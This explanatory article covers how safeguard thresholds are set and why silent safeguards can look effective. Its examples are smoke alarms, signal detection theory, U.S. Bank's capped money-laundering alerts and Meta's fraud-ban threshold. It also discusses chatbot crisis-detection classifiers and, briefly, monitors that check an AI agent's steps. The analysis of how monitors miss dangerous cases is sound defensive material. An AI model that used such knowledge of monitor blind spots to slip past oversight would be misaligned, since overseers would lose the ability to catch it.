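# Safety features that never trigger: how intervention thresholds are set, and how to judge safeguards that rarely fire

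## What is an intervention threshold, and why can a silent safeguard look effective?

An intervention threshold is a level, chosen in advance, at which a protective system acts. A smoke alarm sounds when the smoke gets thick enough. A hospital monitor calls a nurse when a patient's pulse goes past a limit, and a chatbot company's software may send a conversation to a human reviewer when a program rates it as dangerous enough. These are all safeguards, which are mechanisms that act to prevent or limit harm when they detect danger. Some safeguards act when a single score reaches the threshold. Others use a trigger condition, which is a written rule, often with several parts, that the facts must meet. For example, a company might call the police only if a threat names a victim and looks imminent.

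An activation is an occasion when a safeguard acts, rightly or wrongly. A demand is an occasion when it ought to act, whether or not it does. A smoke alarm above a toaster has many activations but hardly any demands. If a house burns down while its alarm has no battery, there was a demand but no activation. The missing battery is much harder to notice than the bad placement, because silence was the correct result on every night before the fire.

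### The chain from signal to action

Safeguards of this sort follow the same steps. Something measures a signal. A circuit, a program or a person turns the signal into a score, or checks it against a condition, and compares the result with the threshold. If the result crosses the threshold, it goes to whoever or whatever decides, and an action follows. The standard names for the parts in chemical engineering are a sensor, a logic solver and a final control element, typically a valve (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2015). Engineers program the logic solver to bring the process back to a safe state, and it can do this without a person.

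A household smoke alarm works the same way, except that it alerts a sleeping family instead of operating a valve, as the plant's system does. *Smoke Alarms* (Lee and Pineda, 2010), a study by staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes the two common sensors. In an ionization alarm, radioactive americium ionizes the air so that a small current flows between two charged plates. Smoke particles attach to the ions and reduce the current. In a photoelectric alarm, a beam of light misses a photocell until smoke scatters some of the light onto it, which makes the photocell produce a current. Both types activate at a set threshold, according to the product-testing company UL (2014).

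The 2012 edition of the American standard set that threshold fairly loosely, requiring an alarm to respond somewhere between 0.50% and 4.00% obscuration per foot (Cleary, 2016, *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*). Obscuration is the share of a light beam that the smoke blocks. Cleary tested 45 models from seven manufacturers, and their sensitivities covered nearly all of this eightfold range. Two alarms that meet the same standard can therefore need very different amounts of smoke to sound.

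Any link can fail, and there are good data on how often this happens with smoke alarms because English fire crews record every fire they attend. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026) counted 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026. An alarm sounded and alerted people in 48% of them. In another 10%, an alarm sounded to no effect, for instance because nobody was in earshot or the occupants did not respond. In 19%, the home had an alarm that did not sound, and in 23% there was no alarm.

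In most fires where an alarm never sounded, either the smoke did not reach the detector (49%), which can happen when the alarm is on a different floor from the fire, or the fire burned in an area the system did not cover (17%). Missing or defective batteries accounted for only about 5% of these fires, but for 16% of the people hurt or killed. Smoke that did not reach the detector accounted for 8.7% of those casualties, presumably because many of these fires were small.

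Smoke that does reach the alarm may be a kind that its sensor detects poorly. Ionization alarms typically take much longer than photoelectric ones to respond to smouldering fires, as Cleary reports from earlier research, and photoelectric alarms are a little slower with flames. In Cleary's own tests, toast produced essentially no measurable obscuration, so photoelectric alarms typically stayed quiet while ionization alarms responded. Both sensors measure particles as a proxy for fire, so the threshold applies to the particles and not to the fire itself. Lee and Pineda define a nuisance alarm as an unwanted activation whose cause is not a potentially hazardous fire, and they point out that the sensor usually detects correctly what is in its chamber.

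Nuisance alarms also lead people to disconnect the power supply. Lee and Pineda describe a randomized trial in Washington state in which researchers fitted either ionization or photoelectric alarms in 757 households. Nine months later, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The usual cause was a disconnected or missing battery, and occupants most often gave cooking as their reason for disabling an alarm.

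The last steps depend on people waking up and leaving. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* (McFarlane, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reviews a 1999 experiment in which the researcher Dorothy Bruck sounded a 60-decibel alarm in family homes in the early hours of two nights. Every adult woke both times, but 85% of the 22 children slept through at least one of the alarms. *Optimizing smoke alarm signals* cites an earlier trial in which an alarm using the mother's voice woke 96% of children, but only 83% escaped.

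### Danger against activation

Ask of every case whether it was dangerous and whether the safeguard acted, and the case falls into one of four cells. For concreteness, suppose a safeguard checks 10,000 cases, of which 10 are truly dangerous. It acts on 6 of those 10, and also on 200 harmless cases. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard acts | 6 | 200 | 206 |
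| Safeguard stays silent | 4 | 9,790 | 9,794 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%). Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which the safeguard acts (6 out of 10, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it acts (200 out of 9,990, or about 2%). Precision is the share of activations that were warranted (6 out of 206, or about 3%).

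The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with precision. In this example, 97% of the safeguard's activations are false even though its false-alarm rate is only 2%, because harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones by almost a thousand to one. Raising or lowering the threshold changes all of these measures except the base rate.

An activation log contains only the upper row of the table. Someone who reviews all 206 activations can calculate the precision but not the sensitivity, which depends on the 4 missed cases. Those are among the 9,794 cases that nobody had any reason to open.

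Sensitivity also depends on which events count as demands. In English fires where the home had an alarm, the alarm sounded about 75% of the time (58 fires out of every 77) and did its whole job about 62% of the time. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, from the National Fire Protection Association, reports that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of fires and battery-powered ones in 81%, but these higher figures exclude fires too small to trigger an alarm. If we exclude the English fires whose smoke never reached a detector and those in areas the system did not cover, the English figure rises from 75% to roughly 90% for the same alarms. Excluding such fires may be reasonable if most of them were small, but they account for about 19% of the casualties in English fires where an alarm failed to sound.

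### Four explanations of silence

Now suppose the log is empty. The safeguard has been in place for a year and has not acted once. There are four possible explanations:

a) There was no danger.

b) Something earlier prevented the danger, so that it never got as far as the safeguard.

c) Danger came, and the score stayed below the threshold.

d) The safeguard was broken or disconnected.

These apply to single cases rather than to whole records, so one quiet year in one house can contain all of them. There may have been about 350 uneventful days, a pan fire that the cook smothered with a lid, a cigarette that smouldered in a sofa two rooms from the detector and went out by itself, and a fortnight when the detector had no battery because somebody had borrowed it for a toy. The log for that year is blank, as it would be if nothing had happened, so nobody could learn from it that the cook had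 dealt safely with the pan fire or that the cigarette was a near miss.

Telling apart the possible reasons for a safeguard's silence requires information from another source. A survey of homeowners, *Public opinion concerning residential sprinkler systems for 1- and 2-family homes*, gives a small example. Among fires that brought out the fire department and set off the smoke alarm, there were 14 in which the home's sprinklers did not come on. Owners said the fire was too small in 7 cases, the sprinklers had been turned off in 3, and the sprinklers were on but did not work in 2. The other 2 owners were unsure. Fourteen recollections are not much evidence about sprinklers, and even these required a second device to establish that there was a fire and someone to ask the owner. The survey had no data on whether sprinklers ran in fires where the smoke alarm did not go off. "Too small" is also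 ambiguous, since a fire may be small because it was never going to spread or because a person got to it first.

Prevention is especially hard to count because a danger that somebody stops early often leaves no record. In the same survey, 10% of owners of homes with sprinklers had had a fire that brought out the fire department, and 9% reported that their sprinklers had put out a fire without the department. Official counts of attended fires would miss those successes. The English figures probably also make smoke alarms look somewhat worse than they are, because a resident who wakes to the alarm and puts out the fire alone may never call a crew.

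A safeguard may be silent because it is broken. *Changes in smoke alarm coverage following two fire department home visiting programs* gives an estimate that 20 to 50% of alarms in homes do not function, and adds that many residents do not know whether theirs does, even though most smoke alarms have a test button. Statistically, how much reassurance a long silence can give depends on how many demands there were on the safeguard, which the log does not record.

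### Why silence looks good on paper

A silent safeguard can look effective, first, because people count it as present whether or not it works. Lee and Pineda cite a 2004 telephone survey in which 96% of American homes had at least one smoke alarm. About three-quarters of homes had one that worked, so counting installed alarms would overstate the number of protected homes. From 2000 to 2004, smoke alarms were not operating or had been deliberately disabled in 46% of reported home fires. That figure does not follow from the other two, because homes that catch fire are not typical homes.

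A silent safeguard also draws no complaints. People know when a false alarm has annoyed them, but the victim of a miss may never learn that a safeguard existed. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*, on a large rollout of alarms in Cape Town, reports that nuisance alarms increased over time and that many households removed their devices. A household that has removed its alarm has no more nuisance alarms to report, so in complaint records it looks the same as a household whose problem has been fixed. After a fire, a crew records what the alarm did, but many other safeguards have nobody to keep such a record.

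Accuracy is the share of all cases that a safeguard gets right. In the invented example, the safeguard is right about 6 dangerous cases and 9,790 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 97.96%. Disconnecting it, so that it never activates, raises its accuracy to 99.9%, because it then gets all 9,990 harmless cases right and all 10 dangerous ones wrong. Its false-alarm rate falls to zero. Its precision changes from 3% to undefined, which looks better in a table because a dash replaces the low figure.

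This is not a quirk of the numbers. Write $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,s + (1-b)(1-f)$$

For a safeguard that never acts, $s$ and $f$ are both zero and accuracy is $1-b$, which rises as the danger gets rarer. A working safeguard is more accurate only if $b\,s > (1-b)\,f$, meaning that its warranted activations outnumber its false ones (a precision above 50%). By this measure, a smoke alarm that wakes a family for one real fire in ten years, but also goes off twice over burnt toast, is worse than one with no battery.

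## How does the choice of threshold decide whether a safeguard fires at all?

Raising a safeguard's threshold far enough has the same effect as disconnecting it. How quickly the safeguard stops firing as the threshold rises depends on how much the scores of dangerous and harmless cases overlap, which is the subject of signal detection theory. Engineers first developed the theory for electronic signals. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, posed the problem of an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is only noise or a signal plus noise. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, studied the same kind of problem in psychology, with people trying to detect lights against a uniformly lit background. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, explains that decision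 theory can handle such tasks because they always carry some probability of error.

### Two overlapping distributions

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, use the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors can look for by measuring fluid pressure in the eye. In their simplified version, a pressure below 10 always means a healthy eye, a pressure over 40 always means disease, and anything in between can occur in either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma from 10 upwards finds virtually every case but also tells many healthy people that they are ill. With a threshold of 35, the doctor misdiagnoses very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with the disease. As long as the two ranges overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, similarly argues that when algorithms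 score people for security watch lists, the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

Suppose, in a larger, invented example, that a company's software scores 1,000,000 chatbot conversations, of which 1,500 are true crises (a base rate of 0.15%). Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 for harmless conversations and 2 for crises. A typical crisis scores well above a typical harmless conversation, but there are so many harmless conversations that about 22,700 of them score higher than the average crisis.

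For a threshold $t$, sensitivity is the share of the crisis distribution at or above $t$, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless distribution there:

$$s(t) = 1-\Phi(t-2), \qquad f(t) = 1-\Phi(t)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Multiplying $s$ by 1,500 and $f$ by 998,500 gives the expected numbers.

| Threshold | Crises caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
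|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,262 | 158,400 | 0.8% | 84.13% |
| 2 | 750 | 22,700 | 3.2% | 97.65% |
| 3 | 238 | 1,350 | 15% | 99.74% |
| 4 | 34 | 32 | 52% | 99.85% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 99.85% |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | – | 99.85% |

Suppose a manager starts at 1 and raises the threshold a step at a time, reading the activation log after each change. At first more than 99 in 100 activations are false. By threshold 4 more than half are warranted and the reviewers have only 66 conversations to read. Everything the manager can calculate from the log has improved, and the number of crises caught has fallen from 1,262 to 34. At 5 the safeguard catches about 2 crises in a million conversations. (The expected number of false alarms there is about 0.3, which is why precision is 88% and not 100%.)

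Precision rises because each step up in the threshold removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the crises. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduces the crises caught by a factor of about 3 and the false alarms by a factor of about 17. Raising it from 4 to 5 reduces the crises caught by a factor of 17 and the false alarms by a factor of about 110. Precision therefore keeps rising with the threshold until the safeguard stops firing at all.

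The figures for thresholds 4 and 5 rely heavily on assuming normal distributions, and real scores may have longer tails. A few hundred novelists drafting suicide scenes could put far more than 32 harmless conversations above 4. A high threshold would then miss nearly all the crises without achieving good precision.

### Ranking cases and choosing a threshold are separate

The software's ability to tell crises from harmless conversations is the same in every row of that table. To show this ability separately from the threshold, analysts use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that the safeguard never acts, and bends up to the upper right corner, where the safeguard always acts. In the example, threshold 1 has a false-alarm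 rate of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.84, while threshold 2 has a false-alarm rate of 0.023 and a sensitivity of 0.50. Threshold 5 is almost at the lower left corner.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) measures accuracy by the area under the curve, $A$. This is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, not the share of cases the safeguard gets right. $A$ is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In the conversation example, it is a respectable 0.92 whether the threshold is set to catch 1,262 crises or 2.

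Swets and colleagues compared three blood tests for HIV and report that two of them ranked samples about equally well, with $A$ at 0.97. At the thresholds their manufacturers had chosen, one caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Choosing between these two tests therefore meant choosing between thresholds, and Swets and colleagues could find no published reason for either threshold.

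People's thresholds can vary even more. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 with ultrasound and 133 with eddy-current displays. Each technician answered yes or no for each specimen, which gave one point on the graph per technician. The points covered almost all of the usable space, with false-alarm rates from 0 to nearly 1. Some of this spread came from differences in skill, since the average $A$ at different bases ranged from about 0.95 down to 0.55. But Swets and colleagues conclude that the spread also shows nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds. Two technicians could see the same evidence of a crack and only one would report it.

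Researchers who compare AI safeguards often want to measure only how well each one ranks harmful content above safe content, regardless of threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on their ability to tell harmful prompts and responses from safe ones in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Its main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity across all thresholds, and its appendix gives false-positive rates at particular thresholds. The area under the curve is a sensible way to find out that models do worse in Burmese than in English, but it doesn't measure how often a given model will act once it is deployed with a particular threshold.

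The mix of cases affects precision here too. Two of the benchmark's three prompt sets contain roughly as many harmful items as safe ones. On a test set like that, the conversation software at threshold 2 would have a precision of 96%, because half the cases would be crises. In the million conversations, the same software at the same threshold has a precision of 3%.

A good $A$ is also weak evidence that a score performs well at the thresholds that matter for rare dangers. Every threshold from 2 upwards lies in the leftmost 2.3% of the ROC graph, so that part of the curve hardly affects $A$. Two scores can have the same $A$ and differ severalfold in how many crises they catch at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

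### The threshold that costs least

A threshold has to turn evidence that is a matter of degree into a yes or a no, as Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, puts the problem. Whether a particular threshold is a good one depends on how common the danger is and on how bad each error would be. Let a false alarm cost $C_F$ and a miss cost $C_M$, both compared with having decided correctly. For a conversation with score $x$, acting is cheaper on average than staying silent when

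$$P(\text{crisis} \mid x)\, C_M > P(\text{harmless} \mid x)\, C_F$$

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that this conversation is a crisis are the odds before anyone saw the score, $b/(1-b)$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio $L(x)$. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the score $x$ is among crises than among harmless conversations. Rearranging, the safeguard should act when

$$L(x) > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

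Swets and colleagues give a fuller version of the formula that lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, and they credit the derivation to Peterson and colleagues. The likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point, so the formula identifies one point on the curve.

In the example the two distributions have simple formulas, and dividing one by the other gives $L(x) = e^{2x-2}$. The best threshold is then

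$$t^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}\right)$$

There are about 666 harmless conversations for every crisis. If missing a crisis is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the bracket is 0.666 and the best threshold is about 0.8. The safeguard then catches about 1,330 crises and raises about 211,500 false alarms. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the bracket is 66.6 and the best threshold rises to about 3.1, where the safeguard catches about 200 crises and raises just under 1,000 false alarms.

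How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what each one triggers. Accepting 211,500 would be absurd if each one sent a police car, but if each one showed a helpline number to a person who is fine, the ratio of 1,000 might well be too low. One score can have several thresholds, each with its own action, as Swets and colleagues suggest for graded responses. A company could show a helpline at 0.8 and ask a person to read the conversation at 3.1.

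A low threshold is not always the cautious choice, because it can do more harm than having no safeguard at all. Suppose a missed crisis is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, and measure total harm in units of one false alarm. With no safeguard, the 1,500 missed crises add up to 15,000. A threshold of 1 raises the total to about 161,000, nearly all of it from false alarms. The best threshold lowers it only to about 13,900, a reduction of 7%. If a miss is instead 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold cuts the total by about three-quarters.

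The base rate can matter as much as the consequences of errors. Manufacturers set the thresholds of the HIV tests when laboratories were screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began to use the tests on people. Estimated infections per 100,000 ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Holding the consequences of errors constant, Swets and colleagues calculate that the likelihood ratio required for a positive result should have fallen from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. False positives had also become more serious, since alarming a healthy person is a much worse mistake than throwing away a pint of good blood.

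When a danger has a very low base rate, false alarms can far outnumber real detections, even with a detector that seems accurate. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a luggage scanner for plastic explosives that would catch 95% of bombs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was estimated to raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags.

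### When nobody will state the cost ratio

Most people who set thresholds do not write down how many false alarms a miss is worth. Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people a hospital should detain as dangerous to prevent the discharge of one patient who turns out to be violent, and remark that no court has ever answered with a number. Yet every threshold implies a ratio, which can be found by solving the formula for it. In the conversation example, a threshold of 1 is best only if a miss is about 666 times as bad as a false alarm. For a threshold of 2 the ratio is 90, and for 3 it is 12. A threshold of 4 implies that missing a crisis is less than twice as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 5 is best only if one false alarm is worse than four missed crises.

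Few people would probably defend that view, but they can approve a threshold that implies it without noticing. This can happen when somebody tunes the software to get the most cases right, which treats both errors as equally bad. In the example, that gives a threshold of 4.25, at which the safeguard catches 18 crises out of 1,500. Swets and colleagues complain about statistical programs that return only a yes or a no, using an unexplained threshold that may well maximise the number of correct decisions. They suspect that the makers of the HIV tests chose their thresholds the same way.

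Leaving the ratio unstated also lets each decision maker use their own. In a survey of medical directors of AIDS counselling and testing centres, 25% would start to discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 0.15, while half the directors would wait until it was at least 0.95. For a patient whose probability fell between those values, whether the subject came up would have depended on the centre.

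One reason for the reluctance is that nobody can measure the harm of a missed suicide in the same units as that of an unwanted helpline message. Another is that an official who publishes a ratio is easy to attack after something goes wrong. Swets and colleagues reply that people can criticize and improve a stated ratio, but cannot examine an appeal to intuition. They also point out that forecasters serving commercial clients have used the formula to set thresholds since the 1970s, although commercial losses such as a ruined harvest are easier to price than a death.

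A rough ratio is enough for many purposes. Because the formula contains a logarithm, changing the ratio tenfold moves the best threshold in the example by only 1.15. If a miss is between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is between 0.8 and 1.9. If all we know is that a miss is at least 10 times as bad, the best threshold is still no higher than 3.1.

The base rate may be the harder number to get, because the activation log gives a badly distorted estimate of it, and a tenfold error moves the threshold by the same 1.15. The log includes only the crises the safeguard caught, so a threshold that is too high makes crises look rare, which seems to justify keeping it high. Suppose the company has been running at threshold 4 and assumes that the 34 crises it caught were all there were. It would then underestimate the base rate by a factor of 44. Even if it adopted the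 ratio of 1,000, the formula would give a threshold of 2.7 instead of 0.8, and the safeguard would catch about 360 crises instead of 1,330.

### How written rules raise the threshold

A trigger condition, such as OpenAI's criteria for referring users to the police, catches some share of true cases, which is its sensitivity. We can therefore ask what score threshold would catch the same share, even though the condition itself has no threshold on a scale.

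Suppose a company acts only when a conversation names a victim, mentions a method and gives a time. Each of these looks reasonable, and each is visible in 30% of true cases. If they are independent, all three appear together in

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7% of true cases. Out of 1,500 crises the rule would catch about 40. This is the same sensitivity as a score threshold of 3.9, although nobody in the company ever decided to be that strict. Adding a fourth condition of the same kind would leave 12.

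The conditions are unlikely to be independent. People who have made a plan may mention all of its parts, and if the same 30% of cases always showed all three conditions, the rule would catch 30%. The conditions could also exclude each other. If people who name a victim tend to be vague about the time, for example, the rule might catch nobody. The product is a starting point, and only a count of past cases can show how far off it is. Whether or not the conditions are independent, requiring another one can lower the rule's sensitivity but never raise it.

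Rules made of steps can also lose information. The US Social Security Administration decides claims for disability benefits in five steps, and Swets and colleagues note that four of them turn a matter of degree, such as how severe an impairment is, into a yes or a no. A claimant who falls just short at one step gets no credit for far exceeding the threshold at another. They suggest combining the ratings into a single score with one threshold, which people could discuss openly. In practice, the effective threshold depended on persistence, because about two-thirds of rejected claimants who appealed won.

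A set of yes-or-no steps can also rank cases well. A rule for predicting violence by discharged psychiatric patients, built from data on more than 900 of them, splits patients on one risk factor at a time and reached an $A$ of 0.82. In a study of heart attack diagnosis, a stepwise rule and a weighted score both reached 0.94. But statisticians had fitted these rules to cases with known outcomes, a check that is missing when a committee writes three conditions from memory.

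Persistence rules require a score to stay above the threshold for several readings before the safeguard acts. The probabilities multiply in the same way, so the safeguard can miss most crises even if each stage looks moderately good to whoever runs it. At threshold 2, a crisis has a 50% chance of crossing on any one reading. If the software requires three crossings in a row and the readings are independent, 12.5% of crises meet the rule. If human reviewers then confirm 60% of the crises that reach them, 7.5% of all crises pass both stages, or about 113 of the 1,500.

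Extra requirements also remove false alarms. Requiring three independent readings above 2 would cut them from 22,700 to about 12. But it is a mistake to add the requirement without lowering the threshold. If the company requires three readings in a row and lowers the threshold to 1, it catches about 890 crises with 4,000 false alarms, which is more crises and fewer false alarms than with a single reading at 2. This improvement depends on each reading adding new evidence, since three readings of much the same text would mostly repeat the first result.

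A second test may also remove fewer false alarms than people expect. When companies screened employees for HIV, a laboratory would follow a positive result with a more conclusive test. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate that, in a workforce where about 3 in 1,000 people had HIV, an employee who tested positive on both tests had a 13% chance of being infected. Better confirmatory tests had made such errors rare by 2000.

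### Repeated checks lower the threshold

The arithmetic runs the other way when a safeguard gets many chances to act and any one of them is enough. If each check has a false-alarm rate $f$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A company that measured that 5% rate on single messages could end up flagging two in five harmless ten-message conversations.

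Sensitivity also rises. At threshold 3, a single reading catches 16% of crises in the example. Ten independent readings, any of which can trigger the safeguard, would catch 82%, but false alarms would rise from 1,350 to about 13,400. A strict threshold can therefore be adequate when a crisis shows up in many readings, even if it would miss most crises that show up in only one.

Checks on one person's messages are not independent, because those messages resemble each other. If the software misclassifies a certain style of dark humour as despair, it will repeat the error ten times on the same users, and the share of harmless conversations it flags will stay closer to 5% than to 40%. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per message, per conversation or per user. This matters even more for a monitor that checks every step of an AI agent's work over a long task.

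## Why are thresholds set where almost nothing crosses them?

To calculate the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors, an organisation has to estimate how common dangerous cases are and how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Organisations often start from something else, such as how many alerts their staff have time to read, and set a threshold that most dangerous cases never reach.

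### Staff capacity: U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, limited its money-laundering alerts to the number that about 30 investigators could handle. The case is unusually well documented because the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted in 2018 that the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York was true. In return, prosecutors deferred the criminal charges.

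American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, for any transaction of $5,000 or more that they have reason to suspect involves illegal money. From 2004, U.S. Bank looked for such transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. From 2005, the bank also ran "Queries", rules that searched for particular signs of laundering. When either tool raised an alert, an investigator was supposed to review the account and decide whether to file a report.

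The vendor of SearchSpace recommended setting Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and the bank did so. The bank could instead have chosen a score and investigated everything above it. A "tuning committee" then reduced the monthly number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. The bank also capped the six of its 22 Queries that usually produced the most alerts.

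A cap like this makes the threshold depend on how suspicious the other accounts look. If the cap is 500 alerts, the threshold is the score of the 500th most suspicious account. When more customers launder money, that score rises, and some accounts that would have raised an alert in a quiet month don't raise one in a busy month. The *Complaint* (2018) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes high-risk accounts that produced no alert only because others scored even higher.

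In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets. It had 30 investigators according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), or 32 according to the prosecutors. Even the alerts the system raised often went unread. In June 2013 wire transfers by more than 57,000 customers (some possibly counted twice) triggered alerts, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of those customers.

The bank also had a rule that once an account had raised an alert, the Queries could not produce another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. The rule avoided repeated reviews of the same account, but it also blocked further alerts just after a sign of trouble. According to FinCEN, a review of only three Queries in 2013 concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Prosecutors put the figure at "as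 many as 6,000".

The people running the program knew that the caps could make the bank miss suspicious activity. As early as 2005, internal documents described the caps as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item". From 2007 the bank sampled alerts just below the caps on several Queries to see what it was missing. In December 2009 its anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to a suspicious activity report. (The memo gives this as 26%, but it is 36%.) He projected that, compared with 2007, suspicious activity reports for 2009 would be up 47% and law enforcement inquiries up 123%, with only 15.6% more staff, and called the team "stretched dangerously thin". He asked for a meeting about hiring and got no answer. He sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators.

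By November 2011 the results were worse. Over the previous year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled alerts from four Queries had led to reports, with an average of 50%, according to FinCEN. The bank was therefore legally required to report about half of the alerts just below the cap. By the formula in the previous section, leaving such alerts unread makes sense only if a wasted review is at least as bad as a missed report. For a Query with a rate of 80%, a wasted review would have to be at least four times as bad as a missed report.

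Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to read the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling and kept the caps. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers identified through sampling would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation had admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers crossed the threshold. It also ignored how long the others would take. According to prosecutors, whose account U.S. Bancorp accepted, the bank stopped mainly because the sampling kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out partly because he knew that the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

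The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned the bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500. The number of alerts then ranged from 380 to 610 a month. Anyone looking only at the settings would have seen the risk-based threshold that the industry recommends. The caps on Queries remained until 2014. The new managers described the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive, but the executive who had been chief compliance officer removed the references.

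The case for caps is that a bank with 30 investigators should have them read the highest-scoring alerts, and a cap is a simple way to arrange that. The reason typically given in the memos that reduced the Security Blanket quota was that Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity and deserved the investigators' time. That is a respectable reason, and later evidence gives it some support. A consultant estimated that keeping the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500, would have produced 561 more reports. If that meant 500 extra alerts in each of those 33 months, only about one in 30 would have led to a report.

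That argument supports moving investigators from Security Blanket to Queries, but the bank also capped the most active Queries, where the sampling found such high rates. The argument also assumes that the number of investigators was fixed, but the bank paid them less than the market rate, and competitors were hiring them away. The 90-day rule cannot be defended as a way of ranking alerts, because it suppressed them regardless of score.

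After a consent order from the OCC in 2015, the bank reviewed transactions from several periods of about six months and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of these, worth over $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. The rest came from other failings, including not monitoring Western Union transfers by non-customers. The review generated more than 24,000 new alerts, about 9% of which led to reports. The 50% rate therefore applied just below the caps, not to everything the bank had ignored. We should expect this if the scores were any good, since accounts far below a threshold should be less suspicious than those close to it.

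U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $613 million for all of these failings (U.S. Bancorp, 2018). infonews.ca's *US Bank pays $613 million over money laundering charges* divides this into $453 million forfeited through the prosecutors, $75 million for the OCC, $70 million for FinCEN and $15 million for the Federal Reserve. FinCEN's penalty was nominally $185 million, but most of it counted as paid through the settlement with prosecutors. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, and its director said subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps. U.S. Bancorp's chief executive said the company regretted the deficiencies, and the company reported that it had significantly increased its compliance staff. In earlier years, the employee in charge of SearchSpace had put off an independent check of the software, noting that it would cost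 "tens of thousands".

### Revenue: Meta's advertisers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bans advertisers for fraud only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance that they are committing it, according to internal documents described by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters in November 2025 (article reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Advertisers who fall below 95% but still look like probable scammers can keep advertising, though Meta charges them more in its ad auctions. These "penalty bids" are meant to make scams less profitable and reduce the number of people who see them.

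If the software's percentages are accurate, a threshold of 95% is best only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one in place. The threshold is slightly easier to justify because Meta imposes a surcharge below 95% instead of doing nothing. But an advertiser rated 90% likely to be a fraud can still reach users.

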